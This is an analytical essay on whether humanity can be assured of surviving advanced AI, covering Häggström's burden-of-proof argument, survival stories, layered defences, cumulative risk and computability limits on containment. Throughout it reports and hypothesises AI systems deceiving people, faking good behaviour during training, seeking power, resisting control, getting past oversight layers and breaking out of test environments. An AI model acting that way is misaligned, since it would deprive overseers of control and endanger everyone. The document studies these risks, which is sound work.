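# Whether human survival alongside advanced AI can be assured, and how much risk is acceptable if it cannot

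## The claim that uncertain survival is unacceptable

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds the best humans at most tasks, including the tasks by which people gain power. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans. Researchers have long disagreed about whether either could cause human extinction. In 2023 many of them, along with the heads of the leading AI companies, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence calling the reduction of that risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some people go further and argue that nobody should build advanced AI unless we can be sure that humanity would survive it.

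In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) approaches that conclusion through a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was not yet out when Häggström wrote. Altman too is weighing a benefit against a possible disaster many times its size.

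Häggström names three differences between the cases. The passenger knows the probability of a crash, while nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. The stakes are far greater with AI, since GPT-5 might do a lot of good and eight billion lives are at risk instead of four. And the driver asks permission, whereas Altman has asked almost none of the people he may be endangering. Häggström thinks all three make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's.

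The missing permission clearly counts against the release. It is less clear that the unknown probability and the higher stakes do. An unknown probability could be below 1% as well as above it, so ignorance counts against the release only if the person running the risk has to prove it small. Higher stakes on both sides don't settle whether the risk outweighs the benefit. The taxi case feels easy partly because five minutes is worth so little. For a passenger with forty years left to live, gaining five minutes would make up for a crash risk of roughly one in four million. If one of the relatives were dying and the taxi were on its way to a hospital, a sane passenger might accept a much higher risk. People who expect AI to cure most diseases think humanity's situation is like the trip to the hospital.

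### The argument in four steps

Without the taxi, the argument goes like this:

1. Nobody can now assure humanity's survival alongside advanced AI.
2. So the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction is more than negligible.
3. Nobody may impose a more than negligible chance of extinction on everyone.
4. So nobody may build advanced AI until someone can assure survival.

Häggström reaches a similar conclusion. He judges it impermissible to keep building more powerful AI without "meaningful guarantees" that it will not one day kill everyone.

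Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence others can check, that a harm will not occur or is rarer than a stated rate. It depends on what people know, so something can be safe without anyone having assurance that it is. Häggström gives a historical example. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The three who looked into it found ignition very unlikely, but they also wrote that their argument was complex, that it lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that further work was highly desirable. The atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not know that when they went ahead with the test in July 1945.

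Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1 alone, because missing evidence of safety does not by itself make a danger large. The argument also needs a rule about the burden of proof: whoever wants to run the risk must show that it is small, and until then everyone else may treat it as more than negligible. Häggström states this rule explicitly. He puts the current risk in double-digit percentages and grants that others can contest his figure, but replies that developers must show that the risk is small before they deploy anything.

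The rule would matter less if the probability were known. Risk ordinarily means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Decision theorists also use the word more narrowly, for cases like the taxi where the probabilities are known, and speak of uncertainty where nobody has reliable ones. Advanced AI is a case of uncertainty. Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He says this figure is not precise. He uses it to express that several basic debates about AI remain unresolved, and he expects them to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. If he is right, premise 1 will hold for as long as the decision is still open, and waiting for better evidence before deciding whether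 to pause amounts to deciding not to pause.

"Survival" is also ambiguous. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future or of most of its prospects, so people could survive one. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control permanently if companies build superintelligence without better safeguards. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as writing that "most people could die" in that event. That would be an existential catastrophe but possibly not extinction. Published odds often combine the two. One large survey of AI researchers, cited in Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in a single question. The popular term p(doom), a person's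 probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster, therefore means different things to different people. The four steps above concern extinction. They also apply to existential catastrophe with little change, except that the probability in premise 2 is at least as high, because existential catastrophe includes extinction.

### Certainty, or a limit

People who accept the argument disagree about what it requires. Some think human survival must be certain, while others think developers must show that the risk is below some limit.

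The clearest text for the strong reading is *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, an August 2023 essay in *Nautilus* by Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) argue that controlling a superintelligence would require tools to explain its choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. They say that today's systems are too opaque to explain, and that predicting what a superintelligence would do would take someone about as intelligent as it is. Without explanations or predictions, they reason, there is nothing solid to verify. That leaves "only probabilistic confidence", which they reject when the stakes are so high. They want positive proof of safety before deployment.

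In 2023 the two asked for a pause. Yampolskiy now wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, though he welcomes narrow AI tools built for particular problems. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compared safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would have to be a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, no matter how much it improves itself or who hacks it. If he is right about control, the strong reading also leads to a permanent ban, because it requires certainty and the condition after "until" in step 4 could never be met.

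Hunt and Yampolskiy themselves remark in the *Nautilus* essay that people have only probabilistic confidence even in mathematicians' proofs. If so, no evidence about anything could meet their standard.

Häggström shows the same problem by changing the taxi case. Suppose the driver proposes a milder manoeuvre, with a 10⁻³⁰ probability of a fatal accident (one in a million million million million million). Häggström would not object, because he runs a far greater risk of death every time he crosses a street. He even thinks that crossing a street has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of setting off a global catastrophe, through a chain of accidents like the wrong turn in Sarajevo that helped start the First World War. He would also accept the release of GPT-5 if it had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. Someone who insists on certainty would have to forbid both the release and crossing the street.

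Hardly anyone will accept that, so nearly everyone, including Häggström, falls back on the threshold reading. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a personal limit of this kind a "Faust parameter". Häggström's is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below what he thinks the current risk is, but he declines to give a number.

A defender of the strong reading can fairly answer that nobody is claiming a risk as low as 10⁻³⁰. If no developer can show that the risk from a superintelligence is below even 1%, building one today is unacceptable on both readings. The readings differ over what would make it acceptable, and so over whether safety research ever could.

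Most public versions of the demand are threshold versions with the limit left blank:

- An open letter of 2023 proposed a six-month pause to develop protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).
- Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that its development will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes that statement as a starting point for a treaty.
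- In polling cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

These phrases specify how convincing the evidence must be, or who must find it convincing, but not how small the danger must be. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, came closer to the strong reading when he asked for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety (Fortune, 2026), though officials seldom mean such words literally.

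The missing number matters in practice because showing that a system is safe takes much more work as the limit on acceptable risk falls. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, describe a "massive increase in rigour and evidence" between everyday reliability and the reliability that aviation achieves. A developer who could show that a risk is below one in a hundred might be far from showing that it is below one in a billion.

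### Why AI might cause extinction, and why sceptics doubt it

Häggström's basic case has three parts. First, a machine could vastly surpass humans in the abilities relevant to taking over the world, because evolution is unlikely to have produced the highest possible intelligence and thinking does not seem to need a biological brain. Second, such a machine may arrive soon, though he considers this the most debatable part. Third, its goals may differ from ours unless its makers solve alignment, which means giving an AI system goals and behaviour that they or humanity would endorse. Almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence (the orthogonality thesis), and almost any final goal gives an AI reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Humans could then die simply because they are in the way. Researchers have also found existing models deceiving people and misbehaving in other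 ways their developers had tried to train out.

The sceptics mainly doubt that an AI able to seize power would want to. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers the question in his title with "nothing much". The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he used to argue similarly that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now counts his old arguments among those that occur to people first and have well-known rejoinders, though he remains unsure how worried to be. The argument made by those who believe in the danger requires that an AI pursue goals persistently and competently, not that it feel desire. Companies are building AI agents to pursue goals in this way. Whether those goals would turn out badly wrong is a more serious question. The orthogonality thesis cannot settle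 it, because the thesis concerns which goals are possible, not which goals training produces.

The psychologist Steven Pinker attacks the first part as well. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes and disputes a passage in which Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. Pinker says that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that he needs no theory of intelligence, because GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent still, and nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human level. That reply seems right as far as it goes. Pinker's point about experiment is still valid, but it is mostly a reason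 to expect a slower and clumsier takeover than in the most dramatic scenarios.

To defeat premise 2, a sceptic has to show that the probability of extinction is negligible, not just low. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) comes close to claiming this for most of the proposed scenarios, which he calls "preposterous", though he accepts that AI has real dangers.

### September 2026

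Specialists had argued about this for years before it became a public debate on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Kaitlyn Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The public was already receptive because both companies had disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* made clear that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it fake.

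The story caused an uproar because a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him. In posts collected in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and added that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. People inside an AI laboratory may use a figure like 10% as shorthand for deep uncertainty, but the public took it as a failure rate that nobody would tolerate in an aircraft or a drug.

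Critics called it marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by the science writer Philip Ball, describes AI doom as a story that the industry itself has imposed. The charge doesn't fit Coxon well, since he left two months before his own shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Nor does it fit well with the survey that Alexander cites, in which over half of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics without company ties, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. This evidence shows that most of the people who are worried mean what they say, though not that they are right. A week after Coxon's resignation, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president to say that people should be very worried about the speed of AI development. Ben Green's *Open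 letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026) presents the letter partly as an answer to the suspicion of hype, since mathematicians can see the progress for themselves.

The positions sort fairly well by which premises people accept. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, hardly needs an argument from uncertainty, because its researchers think extinction is the most likely result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. That risk would exceed any limit anyone has proposed, and they want an enforced global moratorium. Häggström and Irving accept all four steps or something near them. Pinker, Boudry and Ball reject premise 2, and Gowers is undecided about it. The companies' own staff are harder to place. Hubinger accepts premises 1 and 2 but works at a company that is still building advanced AI, as does Anthropic's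 chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". They must either reject premise 3 or believe that if their company stopped, someone more careless would impose the same risk anyway.

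## How humanity could survive advanced AI, and for how long

People who warn about AI usually describe how it might kill everyone, and sceptics usually answer that the description is speculative. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask the opposite question: how would humanity survive? They begin with a two-step argument for disaster. AI will become extremely powerful, meaning powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival, and once it is that powerful it will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that at least one step fails. Cappelen and colleagues find four main ways for that to happen over the next few thousand years, and they call them survival stories:

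- **Technical plateau:** AI never becomes extremely powerful, because the science is too hard.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** extremely powerful AI with dangerous goals exists, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

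This means optimists must also defend a forecast, but they don't have to know which story will come true. If they think each of the four is fairly likely, they can be confident of survival without being confident of any one story, provided that this way of combining the stories is sound.

### What stands in the way of each story

A stall in AI science would protect humanity from advanced AI only if it lasted for millennia. A shortage of training data, or a need for new designs that can plan, might hold AI back for only decades. AI might also be dangerous without being superintelligent. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of AI systems of roughly human ability controlling much of the economy and many weapons. Once AI can do AI research, each improvement may speed up the next. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification in September 2026 that the leading laboratories report that they have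 begun using AI this way, with systems comparable to a junior researcher.

A ban faces a collective action problem. Whoever builds powerful AI gets much of the benefit while everyone shares the danger, and if one country stops alone, its rivals can carry on. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the likelier ways to bring governments together, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the airship. But an accident large enough to frighten everyone is less likely than a small one, and people will be tempted to blame a small one on human error. None of the historical examples has held back a technology for a thousand years. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also doubt that mass unemployment would lead to a lasting ban. They know of no good case of labour unrest permanently ending automation, and the closest example they give is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers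 to pump their own petrol.

The alignment story doesn't require AI systems to be morally exemplary, or even to share human values. An AI interested only in obscure mathematics would satisfy it, and so would one that left for space. But powerful AI would probably still compete with people for energy and hardware, and resist their attempts to control it. Harmless indifference also wouldn't last, because if an AI left humanity alone, companies would build another one they could use.

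Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, replies that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction. Nation states have conflicting goals and plan for the long term, yet they don't inevitably destroy one another. An AI might want some power, as a parent wants the means to look after children, without seeking ever more of it regardless of the consequences. Svarc argues that to make the alignment story look unlikely, Cappelen and colleagues would have to show that for a wide range of goals, an AI's best plan is to seek power even if that destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic, but answer that states hold back partly from fear of retaliation, and that humans may have no way to threaten a vastly more powerful AI. They add that they raised the difficulties with alignment to show that success is less probable, not to prove that it will fail. Svarc's objection works against anyone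 who treats conflict as proof of extinction, but it is much weaker against an argument that only requires alignment to fail some of the time.

Oversight has to work when everything else has failed, and over thousands of years it has to work almost perfectly. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne explain in *AI Safety* why this is so hard. Every safety mechanism depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a switch, which limits how reliable the mechanism can be. Near-perfect safety also requires precision, and each improvement in precision is harder than the last. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, whereas a powerful system can do great damage without aiming at all. AI could help with oversight, but safeguards might still fall behind the dangers at times, and even one short period like that could be enough to destroy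 humanity.

### Multiplying the layers

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat the four stories as layers of protection. They borrow the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which each defence is a slice with holes in it and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Humanity perishes only if every layer fails. The probability of that is a product of four terms:

P(science doesn't stall) × P(no ban, given no stall) × P(alignment fails, given no stall and no ban) × P(oversight fails, given that the other three have failed)

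If each layer fails half the time, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each fails one time in ten, it is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. The paper gives these two cases and three others. The middle columns show the chance that each story saves humanity if the ones before it have failed.

| Estimator | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
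| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Because the chances of each survival story failing are multiplied together, disagreements about single stories produce a much larger disagreement about the total risk. The strong optimist gives each story nine times the pessimist's chance of success and arrives at a chance of destruction 6,561 times lower.

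The authors think the difficulties are too serious for anyone to give every story a 90% chance, and they put the chance of destruction at 5% or more. As a shortcut to that figure, they consider someone who is 80% sure that a stall or a ban will save humanity. To bring the total below 5%, this person must be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work in the remaining 20% of cases. Some people are that sure and can fairly reject the 5% figure. But the argument against building advanced AI needs only a non-negligible chance of destruction. Being 80% sure of a stall or a ban, and 95% sure of alignment or oversight if those fail, still leaves a 1% chance of destruction.

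One of the critics, the philosopher Leonard Dung, objects that there may be more than four stories. In a fifth, humanity might survive because many superhuman AIs exist and the aligned ones hold back the rest. Leaving out a way to survive makes the calculated risk too high, so the method gives only an upper bound. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle and accept the fifth story, but they doubt they have missed much. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons to stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. If the friend doesn't come, the reason is probably on the list. This comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is, because people know from long experience why friends miss parties but have no experience of superhuman AI.

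### When one cause defeats every layer

The words "given that" matter in this calculation because multiplying the rates at which each layer would fail on its own gives the right answer only if the failures are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how large the error can be when they are not. Suppose that ten safety techniques each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they all fail in exactly the same circumstances, nine of the techniques add nothing and the chance is one in ten.

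Even an unlikely common cause of failure does nearly as much harm. Suppose the four layers each fail one time in ten, and there is a 1% chance of an event that defeats all of them at once. Otherwise they fail independently, about 9.1% of the time each, which keeps every layer's overall failure rate at one in ten. The chance that all four fail is now 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091⁴, or just over 1%. That is about a hundred times the 0.01% found by multiplying the four failure rates, although each layer is as reliable as before. A fifth layer with the same weakness would hardly help.

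The survival stories share causes of failure. Very fast progress would rule out a technical plateau and leave less time to negotiate a ban, align the systems or build oversight. A race between countries makes a ban harder and discourages spending on safety. Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges to their stories "structurally independent", but they acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap, since an AI in conflict with humanity would be harder to control. The success of one layer can also weaken another. In one of their scenarios, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because no disaster happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

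The overlap may be worse within the alignment layer. Dung and Mai check seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Training a model on human ratings, training it on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model are among the techniques that cost developers least, and they share almost all their weaknesses. Each could fail, for example, if AI systems learn early in development to fake good behaviour. Six of the seven could fail if models draw the wrong lessons from alignment training and behave differently outside it. Designs with other weaknesses tend to be expensive or to produce less capable systems, so companies have little reason to adopt them. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on reasoning about how the techniques work, and nobody has measured how often they fail together.

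The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests using several independent and overlapping layers of defence, but making them independent is hard. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recalls the Goldsboro accident of 1961, when an American bomber broke up in the air and dropped two hydrogen bombs on North Carolina. Only the final safety mechanism held. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) faults the Swiss cheese model of layered defence for treating failures as random, when in real disasters the risk depends on the structure of the system. The model is even less trustworthy for AI, because a capable AI that wanted to get through would search for holes in every layer, which chance would seldom line up.

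### Alive but not in control

The figures also depend on what counts as survival. Besides extinction, Cappelen and colleagues count as destruction a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They do not count a world in which AI holds political power but lets people run their private lives, though that world would still be an existential catastrophe if the loss of control were permanent.

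People disagree about how bad it would be to survive under AI's control. Cappelen and colleagues picture humans flourishing in a kind of wildlife refuge, or worshipping AI as many people now worship gods, and they point out that believers don't think they are living a nightmare. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), Yampolskiy describes people who are safe and alive but decide nothing, "like animals in a zoo". Someone who cares only that people live, and live well, might settle for the refuge, but someone who thinks humanity should choose its own future would not. Both should worry that people in the refuge are safe only while the AI's goals stay the same, and that nobody could do anything if those goals changed.

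In the exchange over *AI Survival Stories*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh distinguishes decisive risks, such as nuclear war, which strike all at once, from accumulative risks, which build up slowly, as they do before a financial crisis. Humanity could lose control to AI in this second way, without any AI seizing power. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one that waits for human approval, and armies and ministries face similar pressure. As AI does more of the work, governments and employers depend less on people who could once go on strike or refuse an order. Each step makes it harder to go back. Eventually people might still vote and own property, but their decisions would no longer affect anything important.

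Alignment and oversight, at least in the forms Cappelen and colleagues describe, offer little protection against this. Every AI system involved might do exactly what its owner asks, so a search for systems plotting humanity's destruction would find none. Regulators would struggle too, because no single release makes the loss much more likely. The argument's weak point is that people are free to change course for a long time during a gradual loss, whereas in a takeover the AI stops them. They fail only if competition keeps them from acting together, and how often that happens depends more on politics than on AI.

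Cappelen and colleagues doubt that powerless people would remain alive but miserable for long. They argue that if competition for resources led AI to reduce humanity to bare subsistence, the same competition would probably push humanity below subsistence, to extinction.

### Risks that add up

Survival for a year is a much weaker assurance than survival for a millennium. Suppose each release of a new AI model has a probability *p* of causing extinction, given that humanity has survived the earlier ones. The chance of surviving one release is 1 − *p*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *p*)², and the chance of surviving *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So the chance that extinction happens somewhere in *n* releases is

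1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Häggström uses this point to warn against applying a personal limit on risk to one release at a time. His example is 2%, Aaronson's limit for AI development as a whole. Someone who accepts 2% for GPT-5 would presumably accept it for GPT-6 and GPT-7 too, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. After "a few dozen releases", he writes, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. At 2% per release, this happens at the 35th release, since 0.98³⁴ is 50.3% and 0.98³⁵ is 49.3%. If each release carries a risk *p*, the chance of survival falls to half after about 0.7/*p* releases. With a risk of 0.1%, that takes 693 releases.

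The formula assumes that every release brings a new 2% risk, which may be wrong. There may instead be a 2% chance that all models of this kind are deadly and a 98% chance that none is, in which case 35 releases would be no more dangerous than one. A shared cause of failure therefore lowers the total risk from repeated releases, where a single failure is fatal, but raises the risk when people rely on layers of defence, which protect humanity unless all of them fail. The risks of real releases are probably partly shared and partly new, because each model can do things that earlier ones couldn't, so surviving the earlier ones is only limited evidence that the new one is safe.

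Over longer periods, it is easier to measure risk by the year. The hazard rate, *h*, is the probability of disaster in a given year if it has not happened yet. At a constant 1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a millennium. Any constant rate above zero makes disaster eventually certain, because the chance of surviving *n* years, (1 − *h*)ⁿ, approaches zero as *n* grows. Even over the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider, a high chance of survival requires a very low yearly risk. For a 90% chance of surviving 3,000 years, it must be about 1 in 28,000 or less.

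Humanity could have a chance of surviving for ever if the yearly risk of extinction falls fast enough. If the risks in successive years are *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃)…, which is close to e^−(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ + …) when the risks are small. Since 1 − *h* is never greater than e^−*h*, the chance of surviving for ever is zero if the risks add up to infinity. If their sum is finite, and no single year is certain to be fatal, the chance stays above zero. For example, a risk that starts at 1% and halves every year adds up to 2%, which gives humanity about a 98% chance of surviving for ever, even though no year is completely safe.

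Disaster is eventually certain unless the yearly risk falls fast enough. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so disaster is still certain. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of disaster takes around 10³⁰ years to reach one half, long after the Sun has died. So for anyone who cares about the next few thousand years, the size of the sum over that period matters far more than whether the sum over all years is finite.

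### Permanent safety and perpetual motion

Yampolskiy's comparison of safe superintelligence with a perpetual motion machine is, in effect, a claim about this sum. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he asked what the chances are of creating the most complex software ever "on the first try with zero bugs" and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more. He said people can keep up with AI for a while but not indefinitely, because defenders have endlessly many weaknesses to cover and an attacker needs only one. He told The Great Simplification that the 99% chance of extinction people associate with him simply represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence, so the figure is not a measured probability.

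Yampolskiy's comparison of permanent AI safety to a perpetual motion machine is too strong. A perpetual motion machine would break a law of physics, so it can't work even for a while. Formal impossibility theorems about AI are a separate matter, but the argument about bugs rests only on experience. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments from Fridman's podcast into their premises, and they found that this one has an unstated premise that nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely. That is true, but humanity can survive many bugs as long as none is fatal. It can even survive indefinitely with a small chance of a fatal bug every year, if that chance falls fast enough. To show that permanent safety is impossible, Yampolskiy needs the further premise that the yearly risk has a floor or falls too slowly.

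He is right that keeping the level of safety constant would not be enough. *designing for perpetual control* quotes a version of the argument in which he describes the goal as a device that will always guarantee "that the new iteration is just as safe". If every iteration is only as safe as the last, the risk per iteration is constant and disaster is eventually certain, so each iteration has to be safer than the one before.

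The yearly risk may never fall below a certain level. If every safety mechanism depends on fallible people and switches, their failure rate limits how much the risk can be reduced. Developers may also respond to each gain in safety by building something more powerful, which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think has already happened many times. Removing people from the process might reduce the risk further, but people would also lose control.

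Believing in the floor has an awkward consequence. If AI is certain to fail, and if failure does more damage the more powerful AI has become, then safety measures that postpone the first failure are harmful. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne compare this to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall. The chalk lets her climb higher first, which makes the fall worse. They present this conclusion as a puzzle and find it surprisingly hard to avoid.

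The permanent ban that Yampolskiy wants would also face a risk of failure that adds up over time. It would have to hold in every country, every year, although he says that "not doing things is very easy". If it had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would last about a century on average. Its great advantage is that governments may be able to restore it after a collapse, before anyone finishes building a superintelligence, whereas nobody can recover from extinction.

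Yampolskiy and optimists such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun also disagree about the chance of recovery. Koçak and colleagues find that the two agree about what AI can do now and consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects gradual progress in which each new danger leads to a countermeasure. A person's AI assistant, for instance, would block another AI that tries to manipulate that person, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy expects no second chance, and the two also disagree about how quickly AI will become powerful, which affects how much time there would be to develop countermeasures.

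Another reply to Yampolskiy accepts that repeated extinction risks are eventually fatal but denies that AI has to bring them. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if people find one risk of extinction reasonable, they will find the next one reasonable too, until one comes true, so they must refuse now. A commenter answers that success with AI is "not just another draw out of the extinction urn", because it promises lasting safety with no more draws. For example, safe superintelligence might check its successors for flaws and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. Nearly all the risk would then fall in the single transition to superintelligence.

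Humanity's long-term chance of survival also depends on the risk that remains after the transition to advanced AI. Suppose the transition has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If the yearly risk of extinction then starts at 1% and halves every year, humanity's chance of surviving forever is 0.9 × 0.98, or 88%. If the yearly risk instead settles at 0.1%, the chance of surviving the next 3,000 years is under 5%.

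The reply requires an AI that is aligned, stays aligned through every later version, and keeps everyone else from building one that isn't. Such an AI would be more powerful than any government, and ending the repeated risk of catastrophe might well mean that humans no longer control the future. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that the risk would ever end, because people with a perfectly safe system would be tempted to give up a little control for a lot more power.

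The essay's argument has a gap, however. Accepting one risk does not commit anyone to accepting the next, because people can set a limit on the total instead of judging each risk separately. A total limit of 2% would allow one release at 2% and none after it, or an endless series of releases whose risk starts at 1% and halves each time.

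## What mathematical proof can show about an AI system

The argument that nobody can keep complex software free of bugs forever is based on experience. A second argument for the same conclusion uses mathematical theorems. The theorems are sound, but they do not prove that verifying a superintelligence's safety is impossible. If they did, premise 1 would be true now and would stay true whatever safety researchers do.

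### Why no program can judge every program

The theorems go back to the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. If H predicts that the program stops, D loops for ever, and if H predicts that it runs for ever, D stops. When D is given its own text, H's prediction about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

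In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result from whether a program stops to almost any question about its behaviour. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine in every case whether a given program has it. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is under a hundred lines long, which are easy to answer.

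The proof is a reduction, which means showing that a solution to the new problem would also solve the old one. Suppose a checker called C could tell whether any given program will ever print the word "fire":

1. Pick a program T and ask whether it stops. T might test the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes.
2. Make sure that T itself prints nothing.
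3. Write a new program that runs T and then prints "fire".
4. Run C on the new program. The new program prints "fire" if T stops and otherwise never gets that far, so C's answer also tells us whether T stops.

C would therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that T's search never succeeds. The same steps work for any other T, so C would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

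In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues make the same argument with harming people in place of printing "fire". Their program runs T and then carries out an explicit instruction to harm humans, so a checker that could always tell whether a program will harm humans could again be used to solve the halting problem. They define containing a superintelligence as stopping it when its program would harm people and letting it act otherwise. They reason that because a superintelligence could run any program, containing it would require this impossible checker, even if programmers had written perfect rules for controlling it.

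### From an impossible checker to an impossible guarantee

The proof depends on requiring a guard to judge every case correctly, but a guard can keep people safe without doing that. For example, it could let an AI act only when it has a proof that the action is harmless. This guard would block every harmful action, along with many harmless ones. It would fail Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment, which requires a guard to allow everything harmless, but someone worried about extinction could accept many needless refusals.

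The builder of an AI also has to prove something about only one program, and she can choose one that makes the proof easy. Engineers have proved that particular programs never crash, even though nobody can write a general test for whether software will crash.

A superintelligence's ability to run any program makes little difference to what proof can show. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, runs whatever programs its users install, and its proofs guarantee that it keeps them isolated from one another. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme she directs, that verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a manned helicopter.

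Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, while a machine meant to end epidemics or poverty takes the state of the world as its input. They may well be right, but that is a judgement about engineering, and Rice's theorem does not support it.

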